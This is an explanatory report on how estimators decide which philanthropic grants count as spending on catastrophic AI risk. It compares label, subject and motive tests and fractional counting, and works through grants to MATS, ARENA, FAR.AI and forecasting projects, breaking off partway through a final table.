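# Which grants count as spending on catastrophic AI risk

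## How a grant comes to be counted as AI safety

Catastrophic AI risk is the risk that advanced artificial intelligence causes harm on a global scale, up to human extinction, through misuse, accident or loss of human control. Berger and Oehlsen's *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security* describes the cases that most worry a large funder: someone uses AI to design a pathogen worse than any in nature, people hand critical decisions to AI agents faster than they can safely manage, or military systems change so quickly that governments escalate a crisis by accident. The most extreme risks are existential, which *How AI could create the world's biggest problems*, from the careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours, defines as those that would end in extinction or an equally permanent disempowerment of humanity.

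Many funders use a wider category, global catastrophic risk (GCR), which covers any risk of severe or irreversible harm to people worldwide. In practice they mostly mean AI and engineered pandemics. Some of their grants pay for a conference, fellowship or research centre that covers both, so anyone estimating philanthropic spending on AI risk alone has to decide how to count those grants.

### The funders and their lists

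Five funders matter here, partly because they keep such different records. Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is by far the largest. Most of the money it gives away comes from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, through their foundation Good Ventures, and AI is one of about a dozen causes it funds. The Survival and Flourishing Fund has distributed money from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, since 2019, on the advice of part-time recommenders. Moskovitz joined him as a second funder in 2026. The Long-Term Future Fund made small grants, many of them to individuals, from 2017 until August 2026, when EA Funds, which ran it, replaced it with the Transformative AI Fund. (EA stands for effective altruism, a movement of people who try to work out where money and effort do the most good.) Longview Philanthropy mostly advises wealthy donors,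 recommending grants on nuclear weapons as well as AI, and most of the money it moves is given on those recommendations.

The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit with a large stake in the company that makes ChatGPT, is a new funder. According to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, the foundation said in June 2026 that it was finalising more than $130 million of grants for "AI resilience". That category covers biological defence, cybersecurity and AI's effects on young people as well as the safety of AI models. By 1 November the foundation had not published a list of the grants, so outsiders could not classify them.

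Where lists of grants exist, each entry has a few fields. The page for Open Philanthropy's *Biosecurity & Pandemic Preparedness* programme, for example, gave each grant's title, recipient, focus area, amount and date. The estimator picks a year, selects the rows that belong to AI, adds the amounts, and does the same for the next funder. For Coefficient Giving in 2025, Manifund filtered two fund pages by year. Navigating Transformative AI had 189 grants worth $324.3 million and Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities had 43 worth $85.0 million, which gives the bulletin's figure of $409 million. Including the second page was a judgement about what counts.

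The same money can be counted twice if it passes through two funders on its way to a researcher. Open Philanthropy supplied about 40% of the Long-Term Future Fund's income in 2022, so Stephen McAleese's *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* subtracts those gifts from Open Philanthropy's total before adding up spending across funders. Double counting is now also possible with BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that received a three-year grant of $25.6 million from Coefficient Giving in 2025 and has since started making grants itself. Manifund leaves double-counted money in its figures because it thinks the repeats don't change the overall picture much.

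The date assigned to a grant also affects annual totals. An $11 million grant to the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research group at Berkeley, raised Open Philanthropy's 2021 total, though the money was for five years of work. Totals for past years can also change. In the two weeks before 1 October 2026, the 2025 total on the Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities page fell from $97.0 million to $85.0 million, presumably because staff changed the date or the fund on some grants.

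Some grants never appear in Coefficient Giving's public database. Its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (September 2026) describes a $160 million grant that the funder had announced in July for Resolution, a new organisation for alignment research (the study of how to make AI systems do what their makers intend). It was the funder's largest AI safety grant ever, but Manifund could not find it in the database on 1 November. Such gaps are partly a matter of policy: Berger (2025), in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*, explained that the database generally leaves out grants his staff recommended to donors other than Good Ventures, and warned that it gives an increasingly inaccurate picture as a result. Those donors accounted for about 15% of the money in 2024.

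In principle, better records would answer all of this, but there is often no correct answer to whether a given grant counts as AI risk spending. The quickest way to decide is to use the funder's own label.

### What a fund label records

A fund label is the programme or fund under which a funder files a grant in its public records. The label is often better evidence of which team handled the grant than of what the work involves.

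The classification of some grants is uncontroversial. Open Philanthropy, for example, gave $6 million to the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute, which spent it on a centre for technology and security policy. The grant was listed under AI, and the employee who recommended it, a member of the AI Governance and Policy team, is identified in the public record.

The MATS programme, which trains newcomers to AI safety research through seminars and mentorship, is harder to classify. In 2023 or soon after, Open Philanthropy awarded it two grants totalling $2,641,368 under "potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence". In May 2024 it awarded MATS two more, totalling $2,381,609, under "Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building". (Capacity-building, or field-building, means training, recruiting, connecting or informing people who may work on a problem, as distinct from paying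 for the work itself.) A further $709,567 followed in October 2024, and Good Ventures' *AI Safety Support — MATS Program Extension* lists it under AI again. All three records describe the programme in the same two sentences. Most likely, two teams were funding MATS and each filed its grants under its own heading. An estimator who went by the AI label alone would include the first and last of these awards but leave out those from May 2024, although the teaching stayed much the same.

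Some smaller grants also have labels that don't match their subjects. Open Philanthropy's *Arb Research Shallow Review of AI Safety Research* records $5,000 for an updated review of AI safety research agendas, but the grant is listed under capacity-building. Conversely, a $2.32 million grant to Global Shield for advocacy on global catastrophic risks in general carries the AI label, even though it appears in the biosecurity list.

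Labels also change when a funder reorganises. Coefficient Giving (2025) announced on 18 November that it had changed its name and turned its programme areas into funds that other donors can support. The changes to the areas nearest to AI are shown below.

| Label at Open Philanthropy | Fund at Coefficient Giving |
|---|---|
| Potential Risks from Advanced AI | Navigating Transformative AI |
| Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building | Split between Navigating Transformative AI and Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities |
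| Biosecurity & Pandemic Preparedness | Biosecurity & Pandemic Preparedness |
| Forecasting (launched in 2024) | Forecasting Fund, inactive since 30 March 2026 |

"Transformative AI" is Coefficient Giving's term for systems that could change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Its biosecurity fund kept its name and still focuses on catastrophic outbreaks, but Coefficient Giving's *Biosecurity & Pandemic Preparedness* now lists AI among the advances that could make them worse. Coefficient Giving closed its forecasting fund but still makes key forecasting grants through other funds, including Navigating Transformative AI. A forecasting grant from 2025 and its renewal in late 2026 may therefore appear under different headings.

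The capacity-building row matters most for anyone adding up AI spending. Open Philanthropy's *Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building* gives the programme's earlier name as "Effective Altruism Community Growth (Longtermism)". Longtermism is the view that effects on the far future deserve great weight in what people do now. In the 2025 reorganisation, Coefficient divided the programme's work between two funds. A staff member's forum post, also titled *Open Philanthropy Is Now Coefficient Giving*, said the team's members, structure and work had not changed, since the programme had always mixed AI projects with ones that cut across different risks. The director of capacity-building now also heads Coefficient Giving's *Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities* fund, which covers work outside the dedicated AI and biosecurity funds.

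The relabelling seems to cover older grants too. Longterm Wiki's *AI Safety Support — SERI MATS 4.0*, a third-party copy of a grant record, lists a $1,240,840 MATS grant under Navigating Transformative AI, a fund that did not exist when Open Philanthropy made the award. The description still places the grant in the old community-building area. If Coefficient moved other old grants in the same way, someone who downloads the list today will get a higher AI total for past years than someone who downloaded it in 2024, even though the grants are the same.

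### Three tests

An estimator can sort grants in at least three ways, and it helps to keep them apart.

Under the label test, the estimator counts a grant if the funder filed it under an AI risk fund. Two people who apply the test to the same list on the same day will get the same total if they agree on which funds are AI risk funds. Choosing those funds takes judgment, as Manifund's decision to add the Opportunities fund shows.

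Under the subject test, the estimator counts a grant if the work it pays for is about AI risk. The estimator has to read about the work, because the grant's label is not enough. General support grants, which an organisation may spend as it sees fit, have no subject of their own, so the estimator has to judge the organisation's whole programme of work.

Under the motive test, the estimator counts a grant if the funder made it mainly to reduce AI risk, whatever the work is about. The evidence for this is the funder's reasoning, most of which is private. The public records above are a few sentences each and describe the grantee's work more than the funder's reasons. The estimator must also decide what counts as "mainly" when a programme officer had two reasons and never ranked them.

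In an invented example, a university runs a summer school on human extinction. Two of its ten days of lectures cover AI, and the rest cover pandemics, nuclear war, volcanoes and asteroids. A foundation gives the school $300,000. The grant officer responsible works on the capacity-building team and files the grant under a general catastrophic-risk fund. She made the grant because students from earlier schools became AI safety researchers, and she hopes a few more will.

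On these facts, the grant passes the motive test but fails the label test. It also fails the subject test, because four-fifths of the teaching has nothing to do with AI. Changing one fact at a time shows that the result of each test can change without the others changing.

| Version of the grant | Label test | Subject test | Motive test |
|---|---|---|---|
| As described | No | No | Yes |
| An officer on the AI team files it under the AI fund | Yes | No | Yes |
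| The lecturers give eight of the ten days to AI | No | Yes | Yes |
| The officer mainly hopes for biosecurity recruits | No | No | No |

The students attend the same lectures in both versions and only the paperwork differs, but the second version adds $300,000 to the label total.

The right test depends on what the estimator wants to know. An estimate of how much work on AI risk is under way should go by subject, which excludes the eight days on volcanoes even though they had an AI motive behind them. For an estimate of how much funders are willing to spend on the problem, there is good reason to go by motive, since the officer in the example did spend $300,000 on it, though indirectly. The label test measures neither amount directly, but it is easy to apply and others can check it, and it may be accurate enough for a funder whose labels closely follow subject.

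### Counting part of a grant

All three tests, as they stand, give a yes or a no. With share counting, the estimator instead counts a fraction of each grant, in proportion to the part that concerns AI risk. Write *a* for the amount of a grant and *w* for the fraction of it that the estimator judges to concern AI risk, a number from 0 to 1. For *n* grants the total is then

T = a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + … + aₙwₙ

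All-or-nothing counting is the special case in which every *w* is either 0 or 1. Suppose a funder made three grants in a year, one of them to the summer school, and we count a grant in full if more than half of it concerns AI and leave it out otherwise.

| Grant | Amount | Fraction on AI | All-or-nothing | Fractional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment research lab | $1,000,000 | 1.0 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
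| Institute that studies several extinction risks | $700,000 | 0.6 | $700,000 | $420,000 |
| Summer school | $300,000 | 0.2 | $0 | $60,000 |
| Total | $2,000,000 | | $1,700,000 | $1,480,000 |

For these three grants, a narrow total that counts only direct work on AI risk would be the lab's $1 million. The most inclusive total, which counts both border cases in full, would be $2 million.

Disagreement between estimators also affects the two right-hand columns differently. Suppose a second estimator reads the institute's publications and puts its AI fraction at 0.4. The fractional total drops by $140,000, to $1.34 million. The all-or-nothing total drops by $700,000, to $1 million, because the institute's fraction is now below one half. An error in one fraction changes the fractional total by the error times the size of the grant, so accurate fractions matter most for the few largest mixed grants.

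Share counting requires the estimator to invent a fraction, such as 0.6, for every mixed grant. Readers have nothing to check that fraction against, whereas they can check a grant's amount against a public list. Many grants are also hard to divide. Coefficient Giving's call for applications, *Funding for work that builds capacity to address risks from transformative AI*, tells applicants to expect many grants to have both direct and capacity-building components, and the same salary may well pay for both.

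Counting a fraction of a grant still requires choosing a test, because the fraction depends on what is measured. The summer school's 0.2 is the share of its lectures that are about AI, which measures subject. If the test were motive instead, the officer's reasons might be nine-tenths about AI, and the school would then add $270,000 to the total rather than $60,000.

### McAleese's definition in use

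McAleese's survey, which he updated in January 2025, illustrates these choices well because he states his definition and explains much of his working. He counts research that aims to reduce risks from advanced AI, especially existential ones. He leaves out what he calls near-term concerns, such as labour market effects, fairness, privacy, ethics and disinformation, because he thinks the research he counts is more neglected and more important in the long term.

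This test is meant to sort grants by subject, but the result can also depend on the researchers' motive. McAleese excludes disinformation, while Berger and Oehlsen list personalised propaganda that helps an authoritarian government entrench itself among the catastrophic misuses of AI. A project on AI-written propaganda could therefore be included or excluded, depending on how bad an outcome the researchers have in mind. An estimator with only a two-line grant description will often have to guess.

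He also uses other tests. He limits the main analysis to funds connected with effective altruism and to the leading AI companies, which is a rough motive test because it selects funders by what they are likely to care about. For Open Philanthropy, he worked from its grants database. His post doesn't explain how he identified the AI grants, but he probably relied heavily on the label test, using the focus-area column. The Long-Term Future Fund also made grants for pandemics and other risks, so he estimated that about two thirds of its 2023 grants concerned AI safety and applied that fraction to the whole fund. This is the same formula as before, with a fund's yearly total in place of a single grant.

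The count is also a little wider than the definition, which covers research. His examples of Open Philanthropy's AI safety grants for 2023 include $245,000 for a MATS training cohort, and he says elsewhere that some of the movement's spending on AI safety goes to upskilling and infrastructure.

He found university research the hardest to estimate. He notes that most of the academic safety groups he lists already get their money from effective altruist funders, so adding their budgets would count it twice. For the rest, his estimate ranges from $220,000 a year, counting only academics who belong to the movement, to $64 million, counting other people's contributions as well. He settled on a conservative guess of about $1 million, then added $10 million for 2023 from a US National Science Foundation programme after reading its synopsis and finding that it covered robustness and interpretability.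 By his own account, Open Philanthropy supplied $5 million of the $20 million that the programme was to spend over 2023 and 2024.

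## Training, recruitment and community-building

McAleese understandably counted a MATS cohort as AI safety spending, since its members were learning to do alignment research, but the same reasoning applies to a large and varied group of grants. Coefficient Giving has funded courses, conferences, local groups, magazines, podcasts and videos as capacity-building, and it also invites applications for co-working spaces, discussion forums and career advice.

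Some of these grants pay for training in AI safety. Examples include grants to MATS, to ARENA (the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator), which teaches machine-learning engineering to people who want to work on alignment, and to BlueDot Impact, which runs online courses on technical AI safety and AI governance. Other grants fund programs that recruit students and young researchers to work on catastrophic risks generally, who can then choose between AI, pandemics and other dangers. A third group supports the effective altruism movement through activities such as conferences and university groups. Someone who joins a university group may end up working on AI, malaria or farm animals.

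### Two calls for applications

Coefficient Giving runs two open calls for this work, which together replaced a single call for "outreach projects" from 2021. The AI call seeks projects that help people into "work focused on addressing risks from transformative AI". The general call, Coefficient Giving's *Funding for programs and events on global catastrophic risk*, covers "effective altruism, global catastrophic risks, biosecurity, AI for epistemics, forecasting, and other areas". (AI for epistemics means using AI to help people reason and find out what is true.)

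The funder would like AI projects to apply through its AI call, but it tells applicants that their choice is "unlikely to make a difference to the outcome of your application". This makes it harder to sort grants by call. If staff assign grants to funds according to the call, an AI fellowship whose director applied through a different call could be left out of the AI total.

The border with direct work is also unclear. Coefficient Giving says "the line can be fuzzy" and expects many grants under the AI call to be mixed. A university lab seeking general research funding will probably not get it through this call, but the same lab could get money for a workshop or mentorship scheme. When a project also fits another team's call, such as the one for AI governance, Coefficient prefers that the applicant apply there, and it sometimes redirects applications itself. Which team makes a grant therefore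 depends partly on which other calls are open at the time.

### ARENA and FAR.AI

ARENA is a very clear case of AI safety training. Good Ventures' *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator — AI Safety Technical Program (2025)* records a January 2025 grant of $1,037,061 to the programme, which prepares people for technical jobs in alignment, but Open Philanthropy filed the grant under Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building. Open Philanthropy's page uses the same label but gives an earlier, slightly smaller amount of about $1 million.

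The grant fails the label test but passes the motive test and, with one reservation, the subject test. ARENA teaches machine-learning engineering, which is as useful for making AI systems more powerful as for making them safe. It would be odd to leave out a course that exists to fill alignment jobs, though an estimator who wanted every lesson to be about risk might rate it lower.

A few years earlier, ARENA would have passed all three tests. Open Philanthropy filed its first two grants to the programme, $18,800 in February 2023 and about $127,350 that November, under AI. By July 2024, when ARENA received $318,272, the label had changed to capacity-building. Anyone who counted only grants labelled AI would include the first $146,150 and miss the next $1,355,333, and might conclude that Open Philanthropy had lost interest in ARENA when its funding for the programme had grown ninefold.

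The same thing happened to FAR.AI, a Berkeley nonprofit that does AI safety research and runs events and a shared office called FAR Labs. Open Philanthropy's *FAR AI — General Support (2022)* has the AI label, and Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI — General Support (2024)* has the capacity-building label, although both use the same sentence to describe FAR.AI's work. Open Philanthropy also filed an early grant for FAR Labs under AI, but its *FAR AI — AI Field Building* lists a later grant for the same office under capacity-building. Counting MATS, four purposes moved from the AI label to the capacity-building label.

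| Purpose | Grant in 2022 or 2023, under AI | Grant in 2024, under capacity-building |
|---|---|---|
| ARENA's training programme | $127,350 | $318,272 |
| FAR.AI, general support | $625,000 | $2,160,000 |
| FAR Labs office | $280,000 | $1,700,000 |
| MATS programme | $2,641,368 | $3,382,029 |

(The last amount comes from Open Philanthropy's *MATS Research — MATS Program 6.0 + 7.0*, dated June 2024. It is probably a revised figure for the May 2024 award of $2,381,609 described earlier.)

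Open Philanthropy probably put its capacity-building team in charge of most of this work sometime between late 2023 and spring 2024. But it put the October 2024 MATS extension back under AI, and it also used the AI label for $140,382 to ML4Good, which runs AI safety bootcamps much like ARENA's.

In September 2025 FAR.AI received a far larger grant. Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI — AI Safety Research and Field-building* copies a record of $28,675,000 over three years and places it under Navigating Transformative AI. The amount is consistent with FAR.AI's announcement, *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026), which names Coefficient Giving among five main supporters but doesn't list how much each gave. FAR.AI will use the money from all five to expand its research team from 15 people to more than 30, start a governance group, support at least 20 fellows a year and add a third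 annual event to its series of alignment workshops.

Open Philanthropy filed its grant to FAR.AI, which mixes research with training, under AI, but filed its grant to ARENA, a pure training programme, elsewhere. An inclusive total should count both grants in full, since everything they pay for concerns AI safety. A narrow total should exclude ARENA and count only the share of FAR.AI's grant that pays for direct work, but no public budget separates FAR.AI's researchers from its fellows and events. An error of ten percentage points in that share would move the total by about $2.9 million, more than two and a half times the whole ARENA grant.

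The 2025 reorganisation split the old capacity-building programme between two funds, and ARENA's grant could now be under either. Longterm Wiki copied the database some months after the change and still lists ARENA under the old programme name, although it lists FAR.AI under the new fund's name. Navigating Transformative AI seems the more likely fund for ARENA's grant, because ARENA fits the AI call so closely.

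### How MATS outgrew its first grant

MATS has a longer history of changing labels, starting before the programme had a name. In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Berger presents it as an early bet that paid off. Some students connected with the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative wanted a summer programme to prepare software engineers for careers in AI safety, and they worked on it alongside their studies. Open Philanthropy made a first grant of $250,000 in 2019. The first cohort had five fellows, and the programme had no permanent full-time staff. MATS now runs several cohorts a year of around 100 people each and admits 4–7% of applicants.

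The public record of the first grant, however, mentions neither AI nor MATS. Open Philanthropy's *Stanford University — Global Catastrophic Risk Education* matches Berger's account in amount, year and university, so it is almost certainly the same grant. The money went to two Stanford academics who taught a course called "Preventing Human Extinction" and planned to spend it on student research and a speaker series. Open Philanthropy put the grant in its general category for global catastrophic risks. Good Ventures' *Stanford Existential Risks Initiative — Global Catastrophic Risk Education* lists another $1.5 million in January 2021 for the same two teachers, in the same category.

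This is close to the invented summer school of the previous section, except that the outcome is known. The 2019 grant fails the label test and, going by its description, the subject test. Its motive is unknown because the record doesn't include the grant officer's reasons. An estimator probably shouldn't reclassify it as AI spending because of what came of it. Nobody will go back through the other small education grants of 2019 to find the ones whose students went into nuclear policy or left the field, so reclassifying only the grants that led to AI work would raise past AI totals without any change in what the funder thought it was buying. The $250,000 also paid for speakers and student projects that may have had nothing to do with MATS.

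MATS appears by name in the grant records from late 2021, when Open Philanthropy made three grants totalling $195,000 for a two-month programme of mentored alignment research and filed them in its AI category. By October 2024 the category had changed at least four times, first with the fourth cohort's grants in June 2023 and again that November. Searching for a single recipient would also miss grants, because the money for what became MATS has gone to Stanford University, the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, AI Safety Support and MATS Research.

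Some of the money has also paid for research. Open Philanthropy filed $2,321,550 for the research projects of MATS's 2024–25 winter cohort under capacity-building. The MATS fellowship for autumn 2026 gave each fellow $5,000 a month for living costs and $8,000 a month for computing, which looks more like a research budget than tuition. That cohort also had new tracks in biosecurity and in founding organisations and field-building. Until then an estimator could treat the whole programme as AI safety. Under the subject test, an estimator should now count only a fraction of a general grant to MATS, as with a grant to any institute that studies several risks.

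### The multiplier argument

The usual reason for counting training grants is that they buy AI safety work indirectly. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, which a member of Coefficient Giving's capacity-building team published in 2026, describes this as a multiplier. If you take a little time from direct work to persuade an equally talented friend to do such work for the rest of her career, and she agrees, you nearly double your lifetime contribution. Training grants are supposed to work the same way, provided that the field is short of people, that training supplies them, and that they then work on AI risk.

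Some evidence suggests that people are scarce. Berger writes in Coefficient Giving's letter that by early 2025 his technical safety team no longer thought the field was short of useful research paradigms, and saw funding and talent as the main constraints. That supports only half of the claim, since money was short as well. A commenter on the multiplier post expects talent to become the tighter constraint as Anthropic's staff and investors begin to give away their wealth, because the field will have plenty of money but run out of good people to fund.

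Another commenter saw AI progress as a reason for doubt, guessing that perhaps half of the people who take up AI safety in the coming year will never catch up with AI systems as researchers. This commenter would already put less effort into finding beginners. Others replied that most of the good done in this field comes from policy, communication and similar work, and that many recruits become useful within a year. The objection has some force against ARENA, whose graduates are engineers, but less against a course on AI governance.

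Whether training supplies new people is harder to establish. Marius Hobbhahn took a break from his doctorate to join MATS in early 2023 and then founded Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* quotes him as saying that Apollo "definitely wouldn't exist without MATS". But the author calls the testimonials cherry-picked, and some of the other people quoted describe a smaller effect. Julian Hazell, who makes AI governance grants at Coefficient Giving, thinks he would probably have reached the field anyway, but that a career grant and a fellowship got him there much faster. His colleague Catherine Brewer thinks that being around people at Oxford who already took AI safety seriously saved her about six months.

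The difference between bringing someone in and bringing them in early can be put in a formula. Let *c* be the cost of training one person, *p* the fraction of trainees who go into AI risk work, *q* the fraction who would have done so without the programme, and *L* the number of years that a new recruit stays. The average trainee then adds (*p* − *q*)*L* years of work, and each added year costs

c / ((p − q)L)

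Suppose, using invented numbers, that training costs $50,000 per person, 80% of trainees enter the field and recruits stay for five years. If 40% of trainees would have entered anyway, each added year of work costs $25,000. If 75% would have, it costs $200,000. If the programme brings in nobody new but gets the 80% started six months sooner, it adds 0.4 years of work per trainee, at $125,000 per year. These figures exclude salaries. If donors have to pay those too, training is worthwhile only when the money to hire people would otherwise go unspent, so the argument for it depends on talent being scarce.

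Most of the uncertainty is in *q*. MATS accepts about one applicant in twenty, and those it accepts would probably do well even without the course. A fair test would follow the applicants MATS narrowly rejected and count how many work in AI safety a few years later.

There is at least a figure for *p*. MATS reports that over 80% of its alumni now work full-time in AI safety and security. Berger repeats this figure in the letter and notes that his wife joined MATS in December 2025. Even if the figure is accurate, it applies only to MATS. An online course such as BlueDot's requires much less commitment than ten weeks in residence and is unlikely to match that figure.

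Many of those alumni work on safety at the large AI companies. Some people in the field doubt that such jobs reduce the risk at all, and one commenter on the post was glad that recent recruitment would send few new people to these companies. Another commenter raised the harm to other causes, having met dozens of people with years of experience in areas such as public health who felt pressed to work on AI regardless of their skills.

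These are good objections to the claim that training is a better use of money than research, but much weaker objections to counting training grants. A spending total measures what funders spent, and nobody reduces a research grant to account for papers the lab would have written anyway. ARENA's grant is AI safety spending whatever the value of *q*. If all its graduates went on to write trading software, the money would have been badly spent, but it would still count. Similarly, a high multiplier doesn't justify counting a training grant at more than its cost.

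The outcome matters when the activity itself is not about AI. The only reason to count an effective altruism conference as AI spending is that some attendees go on to work on AI, or that the funder hopes they will, so the estimator needs to know *p*.

### Recruitment for catastrophic risks in general

Fellowships on catastrophic risk are the easier of the two remaining kinds to classify. Open Philanthropy gave Pivotal Research £686,000, then about $866,446, for fellowships in which undergraduates and graduate students research topics related to global catastrophic risks. It also gave the University of Chicago $244,728 for a summer fellowship at its Existential Risk Laboratory and filed the grant under capacity-building. The general call has similar examples, such as Condor Camp, a summer programme for Brazilian students interested in existential risk.

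A label test that accepts only the AI fund usually excludes such grants. The subject test depends on what the fellows study, which an estimator can often find out because many programmes publish their fellows' projects. If half of Pivotal's fellows worked on AI, share counting by subject would add about $433,000 to the total.

Counting by motive would probably give a higher figure. The team's remit covers any unprecedented global catastrophe, but the multiplier post describes the team as "mostly focused on AI" these days. If nine-tenths of the team's reasons concerned AI, the Pivotal grant would add about $780,000. That description dates from 2026, so it would be a mistake to apply it to grants from the years when the programme had effective altruism in its name and may have had a different mix of aims.

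### Should effective altruism grants count?

Support for the effective altruism movement fails the subject test almost by definition. The Effective Altruism Global conferences, which the general call lists as an example of past funding, are for people interested in effective altruism, whatever cause they have chosen. The label test also excludes them, unless the estimator includes the Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities fund, which is partly meant to strengthen the movement. If these grants belong in an AI total, it is because of the motive behind them.

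The best evidence for counting these grants comes from the funder's surveys. In 2020 and 2023 its capacity-building team, which gave away over $150 million in 2025, asked people who worked on catastrophic risks, or seemed likely to, what had shaped their careers. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* reports that 60% of the 329 respondents in 2023 named, without prompting, something the team was funding among their top four influences. University groups came first with 25%, followed by the careers charity 80,000 Hours with 20% and the Effective Altruism Global conferences, including the smaller regional ones, with 12%. Only six people, about 2%, named MATS.

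This creates a difficulty for anyone who counts MATS because it produces AI safety researchers but doesn't count the movement. According to the survey, university groups had influenced nearly fourteen times as many people in the field as MATS had. Part of the gap arises because the answers mostly reflect 2020 to 2022, when MATS was new and tiny, but the difficulty remains for those years. The author recalls that before 2023 many more people came to AI safety through effective altruism than do now. Ryan Kidd, who directs MATS, ranks the university effective altruism group he helped run in Queensland first among his own influences.

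The survey cannot supply the fraction an estimator needs, because it sampled people already in or near the field and asked how they got there. Finding *p* for a university group would require counting how many of all its members went into AI risk work, but the sample left out those who chose global health, farm animals or an ordinary career. The author also warns that the team found respondents in an ad hoc way, partly through the organisations it was evaluating, and that people answering a funder's questionnaire may have had that funder's projects in mind. The category "university group" also mixes effective altruism groups with AI safety groups like the one at Harvard, and the latter belong with AI training.

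Effective altruism also has purposes other than reducing catastrophic risk, and Coefficient Giving's general call lists the two as separate subjects. Some organisations in the movement mainly raise money, and those that Coefficient supports raise it for global health and farm animal welfare as well as for catastrophic risks, according to its *Request for Proposals* for such groups. Open Philanthropy's old website placed "Effective Giving & Careers" under global health and wellbeing. If a grant to the movement counts in full as AI spending, someone adding up animal welfare spending could count the same dollars with equal justification, and the totals for the separate causes would exceed what the funder gave.

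On balance, these grants should stay out of any total meant to measure work on AI risk. A total meant to measure how much funders are willing to spend on the problem can include a share of them, preferably on a separate line so that readers who disagree with the share can remove it. The estimator should set that share year by year. More people now come to AI safety without first passing through effective altruism, so a share based on the 2023 survey would probably be too high for a conference held in 2026.

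## Forecasting

Forecasting is one of the subjects in Coefficient Giving's general call, and until March 2026 it also had its own fund. The grants support quantitative forecasting, in which people put a probability on a future event and later check it against what happened. A common way to check is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, so a 90% forecast scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't.

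### What the grants buy

Some grants pay for platforms such as Metaculus, a website where people predict world events, which also organises tournaments on topics that other organisations want to know about. Other grants pay for research on forecasting methods, much of it at the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which the psychologist Philip Tetlock co-founded. Tetlock's earlier work showed that forecasts become more accurate when organisers select good forecasters, train them and combine their answers. Grants also pay for panels of specialists who answer questions about AI.

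Forecasting is particularly useful to funders worried about AI because there are no past AI catastrophes to estimate a frequency from, and plans depend heavily on how fast people expect AI to improve. In Coefficient Giving's 2025 letter, citing FRI's research, Berger wrote that new models were reaching benchmarks much faster than most domain experts or superforecasters (people with exceptional records in forecasting contests) had predicted. He gave this pace as one reason the organisation's leaders were paying more attention to the possibility that transformative AI arrives soon.

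The most important forecasts are also the hardest to check. A forecast about this year's benchmarks can have a Brier score by January, but nobody will ever score a forecast of human extinction. This is one reason funders pay for research on forecasting methods as well as for forecasts.

A forecast reduces AI risk only if someone at a company, government or foundation makes a better decision because of it, so forecasting grants address that risk about as indirectly as training grants do. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* (2026) likewise lists forecasting beside field-building as an area that supports technical safety and governance.

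### How the label changed

Open Philanthropy had made forecasting grants since 2015, and for some years its AI governance team managed them. In *New Grantmaking Program*, Tereick (2024) announced that forecasting had become a separate focus area. He had joined in August 2023 to lead it, and by January 2024 he had one full-time colleague, who came from the AI governance team. The new team sat within the catastrophic-risk side of the organisation but was also interested in projects relevant to global health.

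Before 2024, the label on forecasting money isn't good evidence of which team granted it, because the AI governance team presumably handled all of the following under different labels. Open Philanthropy described some forecasting contracts from 2021 as work on AI risk. Good Ventures' *Forecasting Research Institute — Science of Forecasting* places $6,305,675 from December 2022 under global catastrophic risks, although one stated aim was to reduce existential risk. Open Philanthropy used the same general category for $3 million to Metaculus in 2023, then listed that grant under Forecasting once the new area existed.

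An early version of Open Philanthropy's *Forecasting* page showed 22 grants worth over $26 million, including those from before the area's launch, and the 2025 version showed 31 worth over $44 million. At first, the team's stated goal was to improve forecasts for high-stakes decisions in general. By 2025, it was to improve them "especially" for decisions about existential and global catastrophic risks, such as those from AI and biotechnology.

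In early 2026 Coefficient Giving was considering applications to a call for AI tools that improve forecasting and reasoning. It had planned to spend $8–10 million on these projects. On 25 February, less than three weeks after the deadline, it announced that it was winding down the Forecasting Fund and would support fewer of them than planned. It closed the fund on 30 March, and its key forecasting grants now come from other funds, such as Navigating Transformative AI.

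This last step can raise an AI total even if the work stays the same. In a comment on *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It* (2026), a forum post by Marcus Abramovitch, one reader put the Forecasting Fund's 2025 grants at $15.9 million. If Coefficient Giving made the same grants again through Navigating Transformative AI, an estimator who counts that fund would add $15.9 million to the AI total, or about 4% of Manifund's $409 million for 2025.

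A cut in forecasting grants could also look like growth in AI spending. Abramovitch expected Coefficient Giving to make at least $5 million of forecasting grants in 2026 or 2027. If it made exactly $5 million of them in 2026, all through Navigating Transformative AI, its forecasting spending would have fallen by more than two thirds since 2025, while the AI total would have risen by $5 million.

AI totals for past years would also rise if Coefficient Giving moved old forecasting grants into current funds, as it apparently did with a MATS grant. It plans to keep the Forecasting Fund's page only until the end of 2026, so anyone comparing years should save a copy of its list of grants now.

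### Six grants under two labels

Open Philanthropy put some forecasting grants under AI even while it had a Forecasting team. The largest of the four below paid for a panel of AI experts at FRI. Two others came from a call for benchmarks that test AI agents on realistic tasks. One funded Metaculus tournaments that compare the forecasts of language models with those of people, and the other funded an FRI project with the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt's lab that built a forecasting benchmark for language models. The fourth was for "red-line" evaluations, a term that usually refers to tests for capabilities that AI systems should not be allowed to have.

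Two grants under Forecasting are much larger than these. Open Philanthropy's *Forecasting Research Institute — General Support* is a three-year grant of $10,080,000, awarded in February 2025. The work it funds includes developing methods for forecasting existential risks, estimating those risks and identifying early warning signals. Open Philanthropy's *Metaculus — Platform Development (2024)* is a grant of $2,750,000 to improve the website.

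| Grant | Label | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| FRI, panel of AI experts | AI | $1,071,000 |
| Metaculus, language models against people | AI | $532,400 |
| FRI, red-line evaluations | AI | $125,000 |
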